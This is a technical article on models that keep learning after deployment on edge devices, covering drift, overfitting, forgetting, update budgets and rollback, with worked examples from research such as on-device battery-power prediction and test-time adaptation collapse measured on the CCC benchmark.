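# Models that keep learning on edge devices: drift, overfitting, limits and rollback

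## What it means for a model to keep learning on a device

An edge device is hardware that runs a machine-learning model where the data is produced, such as a phone, a sensor in a field, or the computer in a car or aircraft. It usually has little memory and power. Engineers normally train the model on large computers, test it, and copy it to the device, where its parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) stay fixed. In online adaptation, the parameters, or the stored references with which the model compares new inputs, keep changing after installation, based on whatever data the device encounters in use.

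Engineers want models to keep learning on the device because a fixed model tends to get worse as the data change. Kargar, Zorbas and colleagues (2025), in *Concept drift mitigation on resource-constrained IoT devices via self-learning*, describe a camera that monitored a pear orchard for a crop pest. Dust and rain settled on the lens, temperature swings affected the sensor, and the number of insects changed with the season, so later pictures looked less and less like the training set. Accuracy drops under such conditions, but the model's confidence scores may not. Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *From Edge AI to Adaptive Edge AI*, add that averages hide much of the problem, because failures cluster in short periods of low light, motion blur or lost connection. They make the strong claim that any model meant for long service on an edge device has to be adaptive, except in tightly controlled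 settings such as a factory inspection station with steady lighting.

A drawback of adaptation is that every update after release moves the running model away from the version engineers tested. Their tests cover some range of conditions and outputs, which is the model's validated behaviour. Engineers can keep the tested version frozen as a baseline model, so that they can compare the running model with it and return to it if needed.

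### Three patterns of change

How a device should learn depends on what changes and how often. In *What changes after deployment?*, Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 70 studies of TinyML, or machine learning on microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers inside wearables, appliances and industrial sensors. They sorted the studies by the timing of the change. Let p_t(x, y) be the probability, at time t, of meeting the input x together with the correct answer y. They assume that p_t stays constant until installation and ask what happens to it afterwards.

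In the single-change regime, p_t shifts once, at installation, and then stays fixed. One example is a voice sensor that has to respond to a wake word chosen by its owner. *Self-Learning for Personalized Keyword Spotting on Ultra-Low-Power Audio Sensors* (Rusci, Paci and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the owner records the word three times. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the average of the three lists becomes the reference for that word. The sensor then labels new audio by its distance from the reference and retrains the network on the labelled clips. In benchmark tests on two public datasets, the largest network reached accuracies of up to 93.7% and 94.6%. The labelling step also ran on a real microphone and chip, but the energy needed for training was estimated.

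The second regime is continuing data drift, which Pavan and colleagues call concept drift. p_t changes repeatedly, so what the model learned under old conditions becomes less useful. Pressure sensors are an example, because their errors shift over their lifetime. *In-Sensor Learning for Pressure Self-Calibration* (Saccani, Pau and Amoretti, 2024) describes a very small network that corrects the sensor's reading and updates itself whenever a trustworthy reference value is available. The network needed at most six nodes and 106 bytes of memory, and it cut the error by up to 96%.

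Continual learning, the remaining regime, has the same formal definition as continuing drift, in that p_t changes at some point after installation. The difference is that the model must retain what it learned earlier while learning new tasks or conditions, which arrive from time to time. The survey's example is a headband that reads electrical brain signals (EEG) and learns new movement commands while keeping the old ones. The experiment behind it was a little narrower. In *Train-On-Request*, Mei, Cioflan and colleagues (2024) recorded one healthy person tapping the fingers of the left or right hand over seven sessions. The signals changed from session to session, but no new movements were added.

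After training the model on the first session, Mei and colleagues tested it on ten trials at a time, and whenever accuracy fell below 90% they retrained it on the next ten. Each round of retraining also included ten stored older samples, so that the model did not train only on new data. Accuracy averaged 79% over the six later sessions and 88.81% over the last three. In one session, though, the model never reached 90%. After five rounds of retraining its accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

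### Data drift, model drift and their remedies

Data drift is a change in what the device receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Model drift is a change in the model itself from the version that engineers validated. Either can happen alone. The orchard camera with a frozen model performs worse as its data drifts, even though the model stays the same. An adapting model can drift in a steady environment because of noise or its own mistakes. Model drift can also be what the owner wants, as when a voice sensor learns a new wake word.

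Trouble starts when the movement goes wrong, and it can do so in several ways. Overfitting means fitting recent or noisy samples so closely that performance on other data falls; with three recordings of a word, a model may latch on to the hum of the kitchen in which the owner made them. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when new training overwrites them, which is why the headband's model kept old samples. (The headband study says more about adaptation than about forgetting. Mei and colleagues measured accuracy on the session in progress, whereas a test of forgetting, as Pavan and colleagues describe it, goes back to the earlier data after each later round.)

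A feedback loop arises when a model's outputs influence the data or labels it later learns from. Suppose a television plays a phrase that resembles the wake word. If the sensor classifies the clip as the wake word, retraining shifts the reference towards the television's version, and the next such clip matches it more closely. Pittorino and Roveri warn that when a model updates without labels, the internal score it is meant to improve can keep rising while its real reliability falls. In the extreme case, called collapse, a classifier gives only a few answers whatever the input.

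Designers can guard against bad updates with gates, sandboxes and rollback. A gate is a test that a sample or an updated model must pass before it takes effect. Rusci and colleagues use a gate with two distance thresholds. It labels a clip as the wake word if its distance is well below the lower threshold, and as something else if its distance is above the upper one. Clips in between get no label and are not used for training. A sandbox lets a component learn while limiting what its outputs can affect, sometimes with a simpler fallback controller ready to take over. Rollback restores an earlier saved version after an update has taken effect. To use it, the device needs some sign that the update did harm, and without correct answers to check against, it may keep a harmful update or undo a useful one.

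### What a small device leaves room for

Training a network takes more working memory than running it. When a chip runs a network, it can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works backwards from the error and needs those results again, so the chip has to keep them in memory along with the parameters, the input and any past samples stored for retraining. Training is therefore feasible only if the device has enough memory for the peak. Pavan and colleagues found that many studies leave the stored samples out of their memory totals, though these can be the largest item.

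Memory, speed and power are limited on these devices. The smallest is a processor inside the sensor package, with 8 kilobytes of memory, running at 5 to 10 megahertz on about a milliwatt. The ordinary microcontrollers in the survey have 60 to 512 kilobytes. Almost all studies on the most constrained chips deal with a single change at installation, and none attempts continual learning, which mostly needs specialised multi-core chips. The common way to save memory is to freeze the large part of the network that extracts features from the input and train only a small classifier on top.

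The orchard camera's model occupies 610 kilobytes and needs 608 kilobytes of memory at peak. Processing an image takes the board 442 milliseconds and 499 millijoules without learning, and 565 to 641 milliseconds and 612 to 688 millijoules with it, depending on the version. The increase is modest because learning changes only two cluster centres, one for the pest and one for other insects. A frozen network reduces each new picture to a list of numbers. The picture then joins the nearer cluster, and that cluster's centre shifts slightly towards it.

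Labels are also scarce, because a device in service seldom finds out whether its answer was right. Pavan and colleagues credit the successful applications with treating this as a design problem from the start. Some, like the voice sensor, get a few examples from the user. Miniature drones have taken the correct answers from a second onboard sensor. Anomaly detectors can do without labels because they learn only what normal data looks like. In the headband study, a screen told the wearer which hand to move, so each recording was already labeled.

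Validation is also a problem, because engineers can't test the adapted model before it operates. They can test the starting version and the update rule, and they can replay recorded data as a stand-in for future use, but the model that a camera will hold after a year in an orchard won't exist until the camera has spent that year there.

The recorded data used in place of live data often comes from the wrong kind of task. In their survey, Pavan and colleagues found a persistent gap between studies that propose methods and studies that build applications. The methods papers mostly use standard image collections, and many of those that study drift create it artificially by corrupting the images. However, image classification is largely too demanding for useful products on these chips, while the tasks that do fit, such as sensor calibration and biosignal processing, lack shared benchmarks. The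 largest group of methods papers concerns less resource-intensive forms of backpropagation, but none of the application studies in the survey had adopted them. For continuing drift, sensor calibration was the only real application they found.

Kargar and colleagues found the same gap within a single study. They tested their method on photographs of cats and dogs with steadily increasing noise, and on 3,899 real orchard images. On the artificially noisy photographs, both versions of the clustering method beat the frozen classifier by about five percentage points. On the orchard images, one version scored 0.73 against the classifier's 0.67, while the other scored 0.53 against 0.64, not much better than chance. On both datasets, mean accuracy was identical whether the cluster centres moved or stayed fixed. Any gain therefore came from replacing the classifier with clusters, and learning on the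 device did not visibly improve the average. Comparing the method with a frozen version of itself is easy, and without that comparison the improvement would have seemed to come from adaptation.

### A fault that grows too slowly to notice

An adapting system can also miss something that a frozen one would catch. Take an anomaly detector that watches a single reading x, say the vibration of a pump. It stores a normal level b and, after each sample, moves that level a little towards the reading:

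b ← b + α(x − b)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast "normal" follows the data. The detector raises an alarm when x − b exceeds a threshold θ. (The cluster centres in the orchard camera follow an update of this form too, with a rate that shrinks as samples accumulate.)

Now let a fault push the reading up by r with every sample, and call the gap between reading and normal level g. Each update closes the gap by αg, and the next sample opens it by r, so the new gap is (1 − α)g + r. It stops changing when αg = r, that is, when g = r/α. Starting from zero, the gap after n samples is

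g = (r/α)(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

which climbs towards r/α and never passes it. If r/α is no larger than θ, the alarm never sounds, however long the fault goes on. A fault growing more slowly than αθ per sample is invisible to this detector.

With α = 0.01 and θ = 2, the limit is 0.02 per sample. If a fault grows by 0.015 per sample, the gap between the reading and the stored baseline settles at 1.5, which is under the threshold. After a thousand samples the reading has risen by 15 units, more than seven times the threshold, and the baseline has risen by 13.5. A detector with a frozen baseline would have raised the alarm at sample 134. The adapting detector does catch a fault that grows by 0.03 per sample, but only at sample 110, while the frozen one catches it at sample 67. Noise in real readings will occasionally push the gap over the threshold, but a technician would have trouble telling those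 alarms from ordinary false ones.

If b were frozen, harmless drift from dust or an ageing sensor would eventually set off the detector as well. If harmless drift runs at s per sample, α has to be at least s/θ to absorb it, and α has to be below r/θ to catch the fault. Both conditions can hold only if the fault grows faster than the harmless drift. The rule separates the two only by speed, so no choice of α helps with a fault slower than the drift that the detector must tolerate. Limiting the total movement of b does help. If b can never move more than 5 units from its factory value, the fault of 0.015 per sample still triggers the alarm, though late, at sample 467. But harmless drift beyond 7 units will trigger it too, and someone then has to come and recalibrate the sensor.

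Smoke detectors can also have this problem, because compensation for slow drift could mask the signal from a slowly developing fire. European standards such as EN 54-7 required that compensation not significantly reduce sensitivity to such fires, according to IFSEC Global, a trade outlet for the fire and security industry. However, technicians measured sensitivity only after purging the smoke tunnel and letting it stabilise for at least 15 minutes, so compensation was expected to have little or no effect on the result. The international smoke-detector standard (ISO, 2023) includes an annex on drift compensation.

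### Why guarantees are hard to state

The pump detector is simple enough that we can state exactly what it will miss, but most adapting systems are not. An ordinary statistical guarantee assumes that the model stays as it was during testing, which adaptation violates, and that future data come from the same source as the test data, which data drift violates. Theoretical results do exist for learning under drift, with bounds that loosen as the data change more, but these bounds are easiest to use when the change comes from outside the system.

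A model that keeps learning on an edge device learns partly from data that its own behavior shapes. Pittorino and Roveri call this learning problem "policy-coupled": what the system does affects what it observes next and which corrections it receives. A robot, for example, sees different things depending on where it drives. If an early error leads it to avoid a corridor, it stops collecting the data from that corridor that could correct the error. A monitoring system that calls for an intervention changes the process it measures, so nobody observes what would have happened without the alarm. Replaying recorded data doesn't show what would have happened either, because the recording contains only what one version of the system collected, and an updated version would have collected different data.

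## A battery model that retrains in an electric car

An electric car can manage its battery better if its control software can predict how much power the driver and the heating will demand. With a few seconds' notice of a surge, the software could turn down the seat heaters to lower the peak. The forecast also suits learning on the device because the car can measure the correct answer. After predicting its power draw three seconds ahead, the car waits three seconds, multiplies the battery's voltage by its current, and compares the result with the prediction.

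Bhatnagar, Paule and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device Adaptive Battery Power Prediction for Electric Vehicles*, tried this with data from 72 real trips in a BMW i3, which the Technical University of Munich recorded in summer and winter. They trained neural networks to forecast power one, two or three seconds ahead from ten signals, including speed, throttle, motor torque and heating power. They then picked four networks of different designs for further training on the device.

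Bhatnagar and colleagues held back two trips, one from summer and one from winter, to represent new conditions. The networks' errors were on average 184% higher on the summer trip and 46% higher on the winter trip than on the ordinary test set. The researchers attribute this to data drift, but part of the gap may simply come from how the data was split. The networks trained on part of each of the other trips and were tested on the remaining 30%, so the test set shared the weather and much else with the training data, while the two reserved trips were entirely new. With only one trip per season, it is also hard to tell a seasonal effect from an unusual drive.

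### Compiling the training step into the program

The program on a device normally contains only the forward pass, which computes a prediction from the input. To learn, it also needs the backward pass, which computes the gradient, or how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. On a large computer, a training framework handles this, but these frameworks are often too large for small processors.

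Bhatnagar and colleagues prepare the backward pass in advance. The toolkit ONNX Runtime adds the operations for the error and the gradients to the network's list of operations. The compiler TVM then turns the longer list into code for the chosen processor. This step took the team some extra work because TVM did not yet support all the operations that occur only in training. The car's processor can run the resulting code as it would an ordinary prediction program.

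They timed the programs on two processors on one development board. One is a four-core Arm chip at 1.2 gigahertz with 4 gigabytes of memory, and the other is a core called Rocket at 150 megahertz with 512 megabytes. The table gives sizes and times for forecasts one second ahead, and error reductions averaged over both trips and all three horizons.

| Network | Size of parameters | Training step, Rocket | Training step, Arm | Error cut, single readings | Error cut, whole trip |
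|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNPTS | 0.007 MB | 0.0011 s | 0.0004 s | 0.26% | 3.83% |
| BiTCN | 0.034 MB | 0.021 s | 0.0012 s | 2.33% | 9.48% |
| MLP | 8.1 MB | 1.62 s | 0.079 s | 0.53% | 6.71% |
| TiDE | 20.4 MB | 4.13 s | 0.20 s | 1.76% | 7.48% |

A new reading arrives every second, so each training step has to finish within a second. The two larger networks miss that deadline on the Rocket core, but all four meet it easily on the Arm chip. A training step takes roughly three to six times as long as a forecast, and the gradients at least double the memory that the parameters need. Bhatnagar and colleagues timed the networks on real processors and measured their errors on recorded trips. They did not measure energy use, and no car has yet driven with the system.

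### One reading at a time, or a whole trip at once

The last two columns of the table compare two ways of learning. With single readings, the network makes a forecast, the car measures the power it actually drew, and the program shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have reduced the error:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the error of that one forecast, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. A single reading can be an outlier, so Bhatnagar and colleagues set η to a tenth of the rate they used in the original training. They also score each forecast before the network trains on it, so they don't test the network on an answer it has already trained on.

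The whole-trip method trains after the drive is over, going through the stored data 100 times. Each update uses the average gradient of a batch of 64 to 256 readings, at the original learning rate. The method has to store the complete trip and, by Bhatnagar and colleagues' estimate, needs 64 to 256 times as much memory for gradients. Computing time also grows about a hundredfold, and energy use presumably grows with it.

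Single-reading updates cut the error by an average of 1.2% across the four networks. The largest cut was 7.49%, for BiTCN on the summer trip at one second. On the same trip at two seconds, the updated BiTCN did 1.24% worse than its frozen version. Overall, the updated network did worse than the frozen one in 5 of the 24 combinations. The gains are small relative to the problem. If the summer error is 2.84 times the test error, a 7.49% cut only lowers it to 2.63 times.

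Whole-trip training gave a larger average cut, 6.9%, with a best of 14.88%, but these figures were measured on the same trip that the network had just trained on 100 times. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge this and call the single-reading test more practical. They did not measure whether training on one trip improves forecasts for the next, which is the purpose of learning after a trip.

Only the small learning rate limits how far retraining can change the network. The system has no gate and no rollback, and Bhatnagar and colleagues leave the occasional losses for future work. As a safeguard, the car could run the frozen baseline model alongside the adapting one, compare their errors over the last few minutes, and switch to the baseline whenever its error was lower. This would need only one extra forecast per reading.

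### Overfitting to the last few seconds

The reason for a low learning rate is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter. Let m be the car's estimate of its average power draw, and after each reading y let

m ← m + η(y − m)

(This is the rule that moved the pump detector's idea of "normal" in the previous section.) Suppose the true average is constant and each reading misses it by independent noise of variance σ². Call the variance of the estimate v. An update keeps a share 1 − η of the old estimate and adds a share η of the new reading, so the variance becomes (1 − η)²v + η²σ². It settles where that equals v, which gives

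v = σ² · η/(2 − η)

The estimate keeps 33% of the noise variance at η = 0.5 and 2.6% at η = 0.05. If the readings scatter by 3 kilowatts around the true average, the estimate scatters by 1.7 kilowatts at the higher rate and by 0.5 at the lower. At η = 0.5 the last three readings make up seven eighths of the estimate, so the model overfits in the simplest way: its estimate mostly reflects how the driver used the pedals in the last three seconds.

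The lower rate follows real change more slowly. If the driver turns on a heater that draws 2 kilowatts, the estimate covers 90% of the increase within 4 readings at η = 0.5, but takes 45 readings at η = 0.05.

If the load climbs steadily by 0.05 kilowatts per second, as on a road that keeps getting steeper, the estimate lags by 0.05/η. Its typical error, which combines this lag with the noise, is 1.7 kilowatts at η = 0.5, 0.85 at η = 0.1, 1.1 at η = 0.05, and 5 at η = 0.01. For a climb of r per reading, the best rate is roughly (2r/σ)^(2/3), or about 0.1 here. The best learning rate therefore depends on how fast conditions change compared with the noise, which differs between a motorway and a town. A tenth of the training rate, as in the battery study, is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it won't be best for every stretch of road.

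A network with thousands of parameters has more ways to overfit than a running average. On one cold morning's drive, it might learn that hard acceleration goes with heavy heating because both happened in the first five minutes. Averaging gradients over a batch reduces the noise from single readings, since the mean of 64 independent errors has 1/64 of the variance of one error. It doesn't remove the peculiarities of the trip, which all the readings share, and 100 passes over the same trip make the network more likely to learn them.

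### Storing old samples

A model that has adapted to summer may have become worse at predicting how the battery behaves in winter. The usual remedy is replay, which means retraining on a mix of new and stored samples, as the EEG headband did. Bhatnagar and colleagues decided against it because the stored samples take up memory and training on them takes too long for a one-second forecast.

Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, ran a small experiment that shows what a car's model might lose by retraining this way. They trained an image classifier on pictures in one style at a time, changing the style every 100 steps. By the end of a cartoon phase, it recognised 80% of cartoons. After 100 steps on photographs alone, it recognised 20%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among the seven categories. With replay, where a fifth of the training data came from earlier styles,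 it still recognised 64% of cartoons after the photograph phase. It learned the photographs more slowly, reaching 72% instead of 78%. When the cartoons came back, it reached 80% by the end of that phase, compared with 70% without replay.

The number of samples to keep depends on the device's memory. In *Orion*, Li, Dutt and Liu (2026) varied the number of stored samples in simulated driving scenes and measured how much earlier learning the network retained. Retention rose steeply up to 1,000 samples and was almost complete at 10,000. Total memory use stayed between 4.2 and 4.7 gigabytes up to 10,000 samples but reached about 9 gigabytes at 100,000, which is more than many edge devices have.

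Orion is a controller that adjusts the store while the device learns. After each portion of new data, it combines accuracy, retention, training time and free memory into a single score. It enlarges the training batches and the store when the score is above a threshold, and shrinks them when the score is below it. The threshold falls over time because later portions take more work. Li and colleagues ran Orion on a server and two Jetson boards, which are small computers common in robots. In a robot case study with four learning algorithms and three kinds of change, Orion never ran out of memory. Two of the fixed configurations in the comparison each ran out in 3 of the 12 cases, and another ran out in all 12.

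However, Orion can avoid a crash and still forget much of what it learned. With balanced settings on one of the boards, it scored 0.86 for accuracy and 0.58 for retention on a simple image collection divided into ten portions, but only 0.20 and 0.19 on a larger one in 79 portions. Retention can also be high because the model learned little. On a collection with 100 categories, Orion retained 0.94 of what it had learned, but its accuracy was only 0.17.

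Li and colleagues report that Orion takes up 0.47% to 2.10% of a run's time and less than 0.1% of its energy. Each energy figure, from 33 to 56 joules per run, is exactly the added running time multiplied by 15 watts, so the figures appear to be calculated rather than measured. They cover only the controller's overhead, not the energy used for training.

### When an update is worth its cost

The battery system updates at every opportunity, which is wasteful on a steady motorway drive. Piaseczny and colleagues focus on when to update. Their policy, RCCDA (resource-constrained concept drift adaptation), limits how much the device can update but lets it space the updates unevenly.

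Let λ be the cost of one update, in energy or time, and B the average amount that the device may spend per step. The policy keeps a running debt Q, which starts at zero. After every step Q falls by B, though never below zero, and an update adds λ to it. The device updates when

V·G > λQ + λ²/2 − λB

G estimates how much the model would gain from an update, and V sets how much that gain counts against cost. The exact gain depends on data the device hasn't seen yet, so Piaseczny and colleagues estimate it from past errors:

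G = K_p(f_now − f_min) + K_d(f_now − f_previous)

Here f is the model's loss, a measure of its error, and f_min is the lowest loss so far. The K_p term grows when the loss is above f_min, and the K_d term grows when the loss has just risen. The designer sets the constants K_p and K_d.

For example, λ = 1 and B = 0.1 give the device a budget of one update per ten steps. With V = 10, K_p = 1, K_d = 0.1 and no debt, the right-hand side is 0.4. If the loss jumps from its minimum of 0.5 to 1.2, G is 0.77 and V·G is 7.7, so the device updates. Each update raises the debt by a net 0.9. If the loss stays at 1.2, the device makes eight updates in a row, skips seven steps, and then settles into one update every ten steps. If the updates bring the loss back towards 0.5, they stop much sooner.

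This example shows why the budget holds in the long run. The device can exceed its total budget by at most the debt left at the end, which here is below 7.5. Over 250 steps, that is less than 0.03 per step above the allowed 0.1, and the excess shrinks as the run gets longer. Piaseczny and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming the gain is estimated perfectly. No comparable guarantee holds for accuracy, because their bounds on the learning itself do not shrink to zero while the data keep drifting.

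In their tests, the policy did best when conditions changed abruptly. On seven categories of pictures in four styles, with sudden changes at random times, it averaged 73.0% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for the best of four simpler policies with the same budget. When new styles came in slowly, the timing of updates hardly mattered, and the policy averaged 72.0% compared with 71.7%. The decision needs only 276 bytes and took about two microseconds on the team's server. A standard statistical drift detector added almost 2 milliseconds to the normal work.

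Piaseczny and colleagues simulated all of this on a server with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, not on an edge device. They also tuned K_p and K_d separately for each data set and drift pattern, but no one knows in advance which pattern a car will meet. The policy uses the current loss at every step, and calculating the loss requires correct answers. For battery power, these are available without extra effort. When the team added random errors of 30% to the loss and retuned the constants, accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 77.4%.

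### Borrowing labels from a larger model

Drones and dashcams have no instrument that measures whether the object ahead was really a bicycle, so *Remembrall* (Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gets labels from a second neural network, the teacher, which is more accurate than the small network in regular use but too slow to run on every frame. Every 30 seconds, the system pauses, has the teacher label a few recent images, and retrains the small network on them. The small network misses frames while it trains, because these chips can't run training and recognition on the graphics processor at the same time.

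It therefore matters where training starts. Remembrall keeps two copies of the small network in memory. The specialised copy works on the current scene, and the base copy holds what the scenes have in common. For each new scene, the system makes a fresh specialised copy from the base. The base is usually closer to what the new scene requires, so a few examples are enough. The previous specialised copy would first have to unlearn details of the last scene, such as its lighting and layout.

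The system also filters those examples. While the specialised copy works, a sampler discards objects that the network represents in nearly the same way as ones already chosen. Just before training, the base copy runs on the remaining objects, and the system sends the teacher the 5% for which the base copy's predictions are least certain. Ramanujam and colleagues report that this achieves accuracy comparable to random sampling with a training set 8 to 14 times smaller. Most training sessions last two to six seconds. Without the selection step, median accuracy on the drone hardware fell from 69.3% to 39.7%, mainly because training took much longer.

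After each session the system moves the base towards the specialised copy:

base ← (1 − ν)·base + ν·specialised

This method applies the same running estimate to whole networks instead of power readings, and it raises the same problem of choosing a rate. Remembrall switches between two rates. It sets ν to 0.3 if the current scene resembles the previous one and to 0.05 if it looks very different, since the drone may only be passing through a tunnel. In a test with videos stitched together from 30-second pieces, a version that copied each specialised network fully into the base overfitted to a brief change of scene and did worse when the old scene returned. A version with a fixed rate of 0.1 handled the interruption better but was slow to adapt to a lasting change. The switching version handled both well, although all three lost accuracy when a new scene first appeared.

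Ramanujam and colleagues tested the system on more than 50 hours of drone and dashcam footage from YouTube, processed on the kinds of chip found in such devices. Its median accuracy was 18% to 45% higher than that of two earlier systems, Ekya, which keeps retraining its latest model, and RECL, which keeps a library of old ones. It also used 2.8 to 10 times less computation for retraining. Both earlier systems were designed for larger machines, and on the drone's chip, retraining took up 84% of Ekya's computing time.

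The accuracy figures measure agreement with the teacher, because the team used the teacher's labels as the correct answers. If the teacher labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the small network learns the mistake and its answer is scored as correct. The car's power readings can also be wrong if a current sensor drifts, but a technician can check the sensor against a better one. Someone would have to label some of the footage by hand to find the teacher's mistakes.

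## Image classifiers that adapt without labels

In test-time adaptation, a device updates its model on the same unlabelled inputs that the model has to classify. A car can check its predictions against the power it actually drew, and a drone can get labels from a larger network, but a wildlife camera may have no such source of correct answers. When fog rolls in, it has only the foggy pictures and the model's guesses about them. Since the method can't measure accuracy without labels, it usually uses the model's confidence as a substitute.

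### Lowering entropy, batch by batch

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed the method on which many later ones build. It measures confidence by entropy:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to category c. With two categories, a 50–50 guess has an entropy of 0.69, a prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 has 0.67, one of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.33, and complete certainty has zero. Nothing in the formula refers to the correct answer.

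Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each feature x that the previous layer has computed and rescales it:

x′ = γ(x − m)/s + β

Here m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. Fog changes the typical values of many features, so the m and s from the training data no longer fit. Tent runs in a loop:

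1. The network classifies a batch of pictures, say 64. It calculates m and s from this batch.
2. The program computes the entropy of each prediction and averages it over the batch.
3. Backpropagation shows how that average depends on γ and β, and the program moves both a small step in the direction that lowers it. All other parameters stay fixed.
4. The next batch arrives, and the network classifies it with the new γ and β.

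The network uses the same γ and β for every picture, so a step that makes its prediction for one foggy picture more confident also changes how it processes the rest. If most of the confident predictions are right, the shared change tends to correct for the fog. When *Tent* appeared, its method had the lowest published error on ImageNet-C, a large collection of photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather.

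Many later methods change only one part of this loop. Liang, He and Tan's *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which learns only from images whose predictions have low entropy, and SAR, which favors parameters where small changes hardly affect the entropy.

### Why confidence can rise while accuracy falls

A network that labels every image "fox" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible score, even though it misclassifies every image of anything else. Wang and colleagues knew that too much progress on a substitute task can interfere with the real one, but they wrote that their entropy objective needed no special limits, which turned out to be too optimistic.

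A classifier with two categories shows where the trouble comes from. Let z be its score for a picture, positive for fox and negative for badger, so that the probability of fox is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the entropy is −z·p(1 − p), and a step that lowers it therefore changes the score to

z + η·z·p(1 − p)

with η as the learning rate. The added term always has the same sign as z. Every guess moves further in the direction it already leans, whether or not it is right.

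Now suppose the device can adjust only one number, b, which it adds to every score. Each batch holds one fox with score a and one badger with score −a. At b = 0, the classifier gets both right with equal confidence, and the two pushes on b cancel out. If b is slightly above zero, the fox pushes b up and the badger pushes it down, and b moves in the direction of the stronger push. The push, z·p(1 − p), is strongest at a score of about 1.54, or 82% confidence.

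If the classifier is more than 82% confident about both pictures, the badger picture has the larger effect on b, and b returns to zero. Below 82%, the fox picture has the larger effect, so b keeps growing until the classifier calls both animals foxes. The rule is therefore stable on clear pictures but can become unstable on blurred ones.

Clear pictures don't protect the model from a long run of one category. With a = 2, or 88% confidence, b still returns to zero after a small disturbance, but not once it exceeds about 1.6. If every picture shows a fox and the model updates after each one with η = 0.1, b passes 1.6 after a little over 110 pictures. After that, even balanced batches push b higher.

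Real networks have thousands of adjustable numbers, but they can fail in a similar way. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) used Tent to adapt a tiny network on two artificial clouds of points. Accuracy rose and stayed high with moderate noise, but with much stronger noise in one direction it rose and then fell, because Tent increased the network's confidence by making it follow the noise. The adapted parameters kept growing in both this network and a full-sized one. In the full-sized network, the growth became obvious only after accuracy had dropped, so it would make a poor warning sign.

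### A test with 7.5 million pictures

Researchers had already seen Tent deteriorate, and several had built methods to prevent it. The usual test of these methods uses 750,000 images with 15 kinds of corruption, changing abruptly from one kind to the next. Press and colleagues suspected that this test was too short to show whether the methods worked.

Press and colleagues built their own benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), which uses 7.5 million pictures per run. Each picture has two corruptions. One fades out in small steps while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. They first measured the accuracy of a frozen ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each combination, using 463 million corrupted pictures. They then chose steps that kept its accuracy about the same throughout a run: 34% on the Easy level, 17% on Medium and 2% on Hard. So if an adapting model gets worse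 during a run, it isn't because the pictures became harder. There were 27 runs, covering three levels, three speeds of change and three sequences of corruptions.

The table shows the mean accuracy in percent for ResNet-50, which had to choose among 1,000 categories. Guessing would give 0.1%.

| Method | What it does | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | Nothing | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
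| BN | Recalculates m and s for each batch | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | Also lowers entropy | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RPL | Learns from a teacher copy, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| CPL | Uses a loss found by a separate learning step | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| SLR | Adds a reward for using all categories evenly | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| CoTTA | Restores 0.1% of the weights at every step | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
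| ETA | Learns only from selected pictures | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | ETA, plus a penalty for leaving the original weights | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | ETA, plus a full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent, RPL, CPL, SLR and CoTTA fell below the frozen network on all three levels, and ETA did so on Medium and Hard. EATA stayed above it here. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, EATA scored 38.5% on Medium against 42.0% for the frozen version. (Press and colleagues call any model that does worse than its frozen version "collapsed". This is broader than the meaning of collapse given earlier.)

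Much of this did not show up in the shorter test. CoTTA scored 34.0% there and ETA scored 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for the frozen network, so both looked like clear improvements. An engineer who had tried either method on a few hundred thousand pictures would have had good reason to install it.

BN did well for such a simple method. It recalculates the mean m and standard deviation s for each batch and then discards them, so errors can't accumulate across batches. Most of the methods that learned more ended up less accurate than BN.

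Tent did not collapse on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, even after 100 million pictures. The risk depends on the task, and a model on a device with a few easy categories may never collapse. Press and colleagues ran all of these tests on Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, which are used in desktop computers and servers, not cameras.

### Turning the model off and on again

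RDumb lets the model adapt for a while and then restores all the original parameters. In between it uses the loss from ETA:

L = w·H(y)

where y is the list of predicted probabilities for one picture. The weight w is exp(H₀ − H(y)) if the picture passes two gates, and zero if it fails either of them.

The first gate excludes pictures the network is very unsure about by requiring the entropy to be below H₀ = 0.4·ln 1000, or about 2.76. Among the rest, more confident predictions get more weight, with a weight of 5.8 at an entropy of 1 and 1.3 at an entropy of 2.5.

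The second gate requires the cosine between y and the average of all earlier predictions to be below 0.05. If the network has used all 1,000 categories equally, a fully confident prediction has a cosine of 1/√1000, or 0.03, and passes. If its category has already come up twice as often as the others, the cosine is 0.06 and the network doesn't learn from the picture. The gate thus slows the drift towards predicting only a few categories. However, the cosine also depends on the number of categories. With ten equally frequent categories it is 0.32, so the published threshold would exclude every confident prediction.

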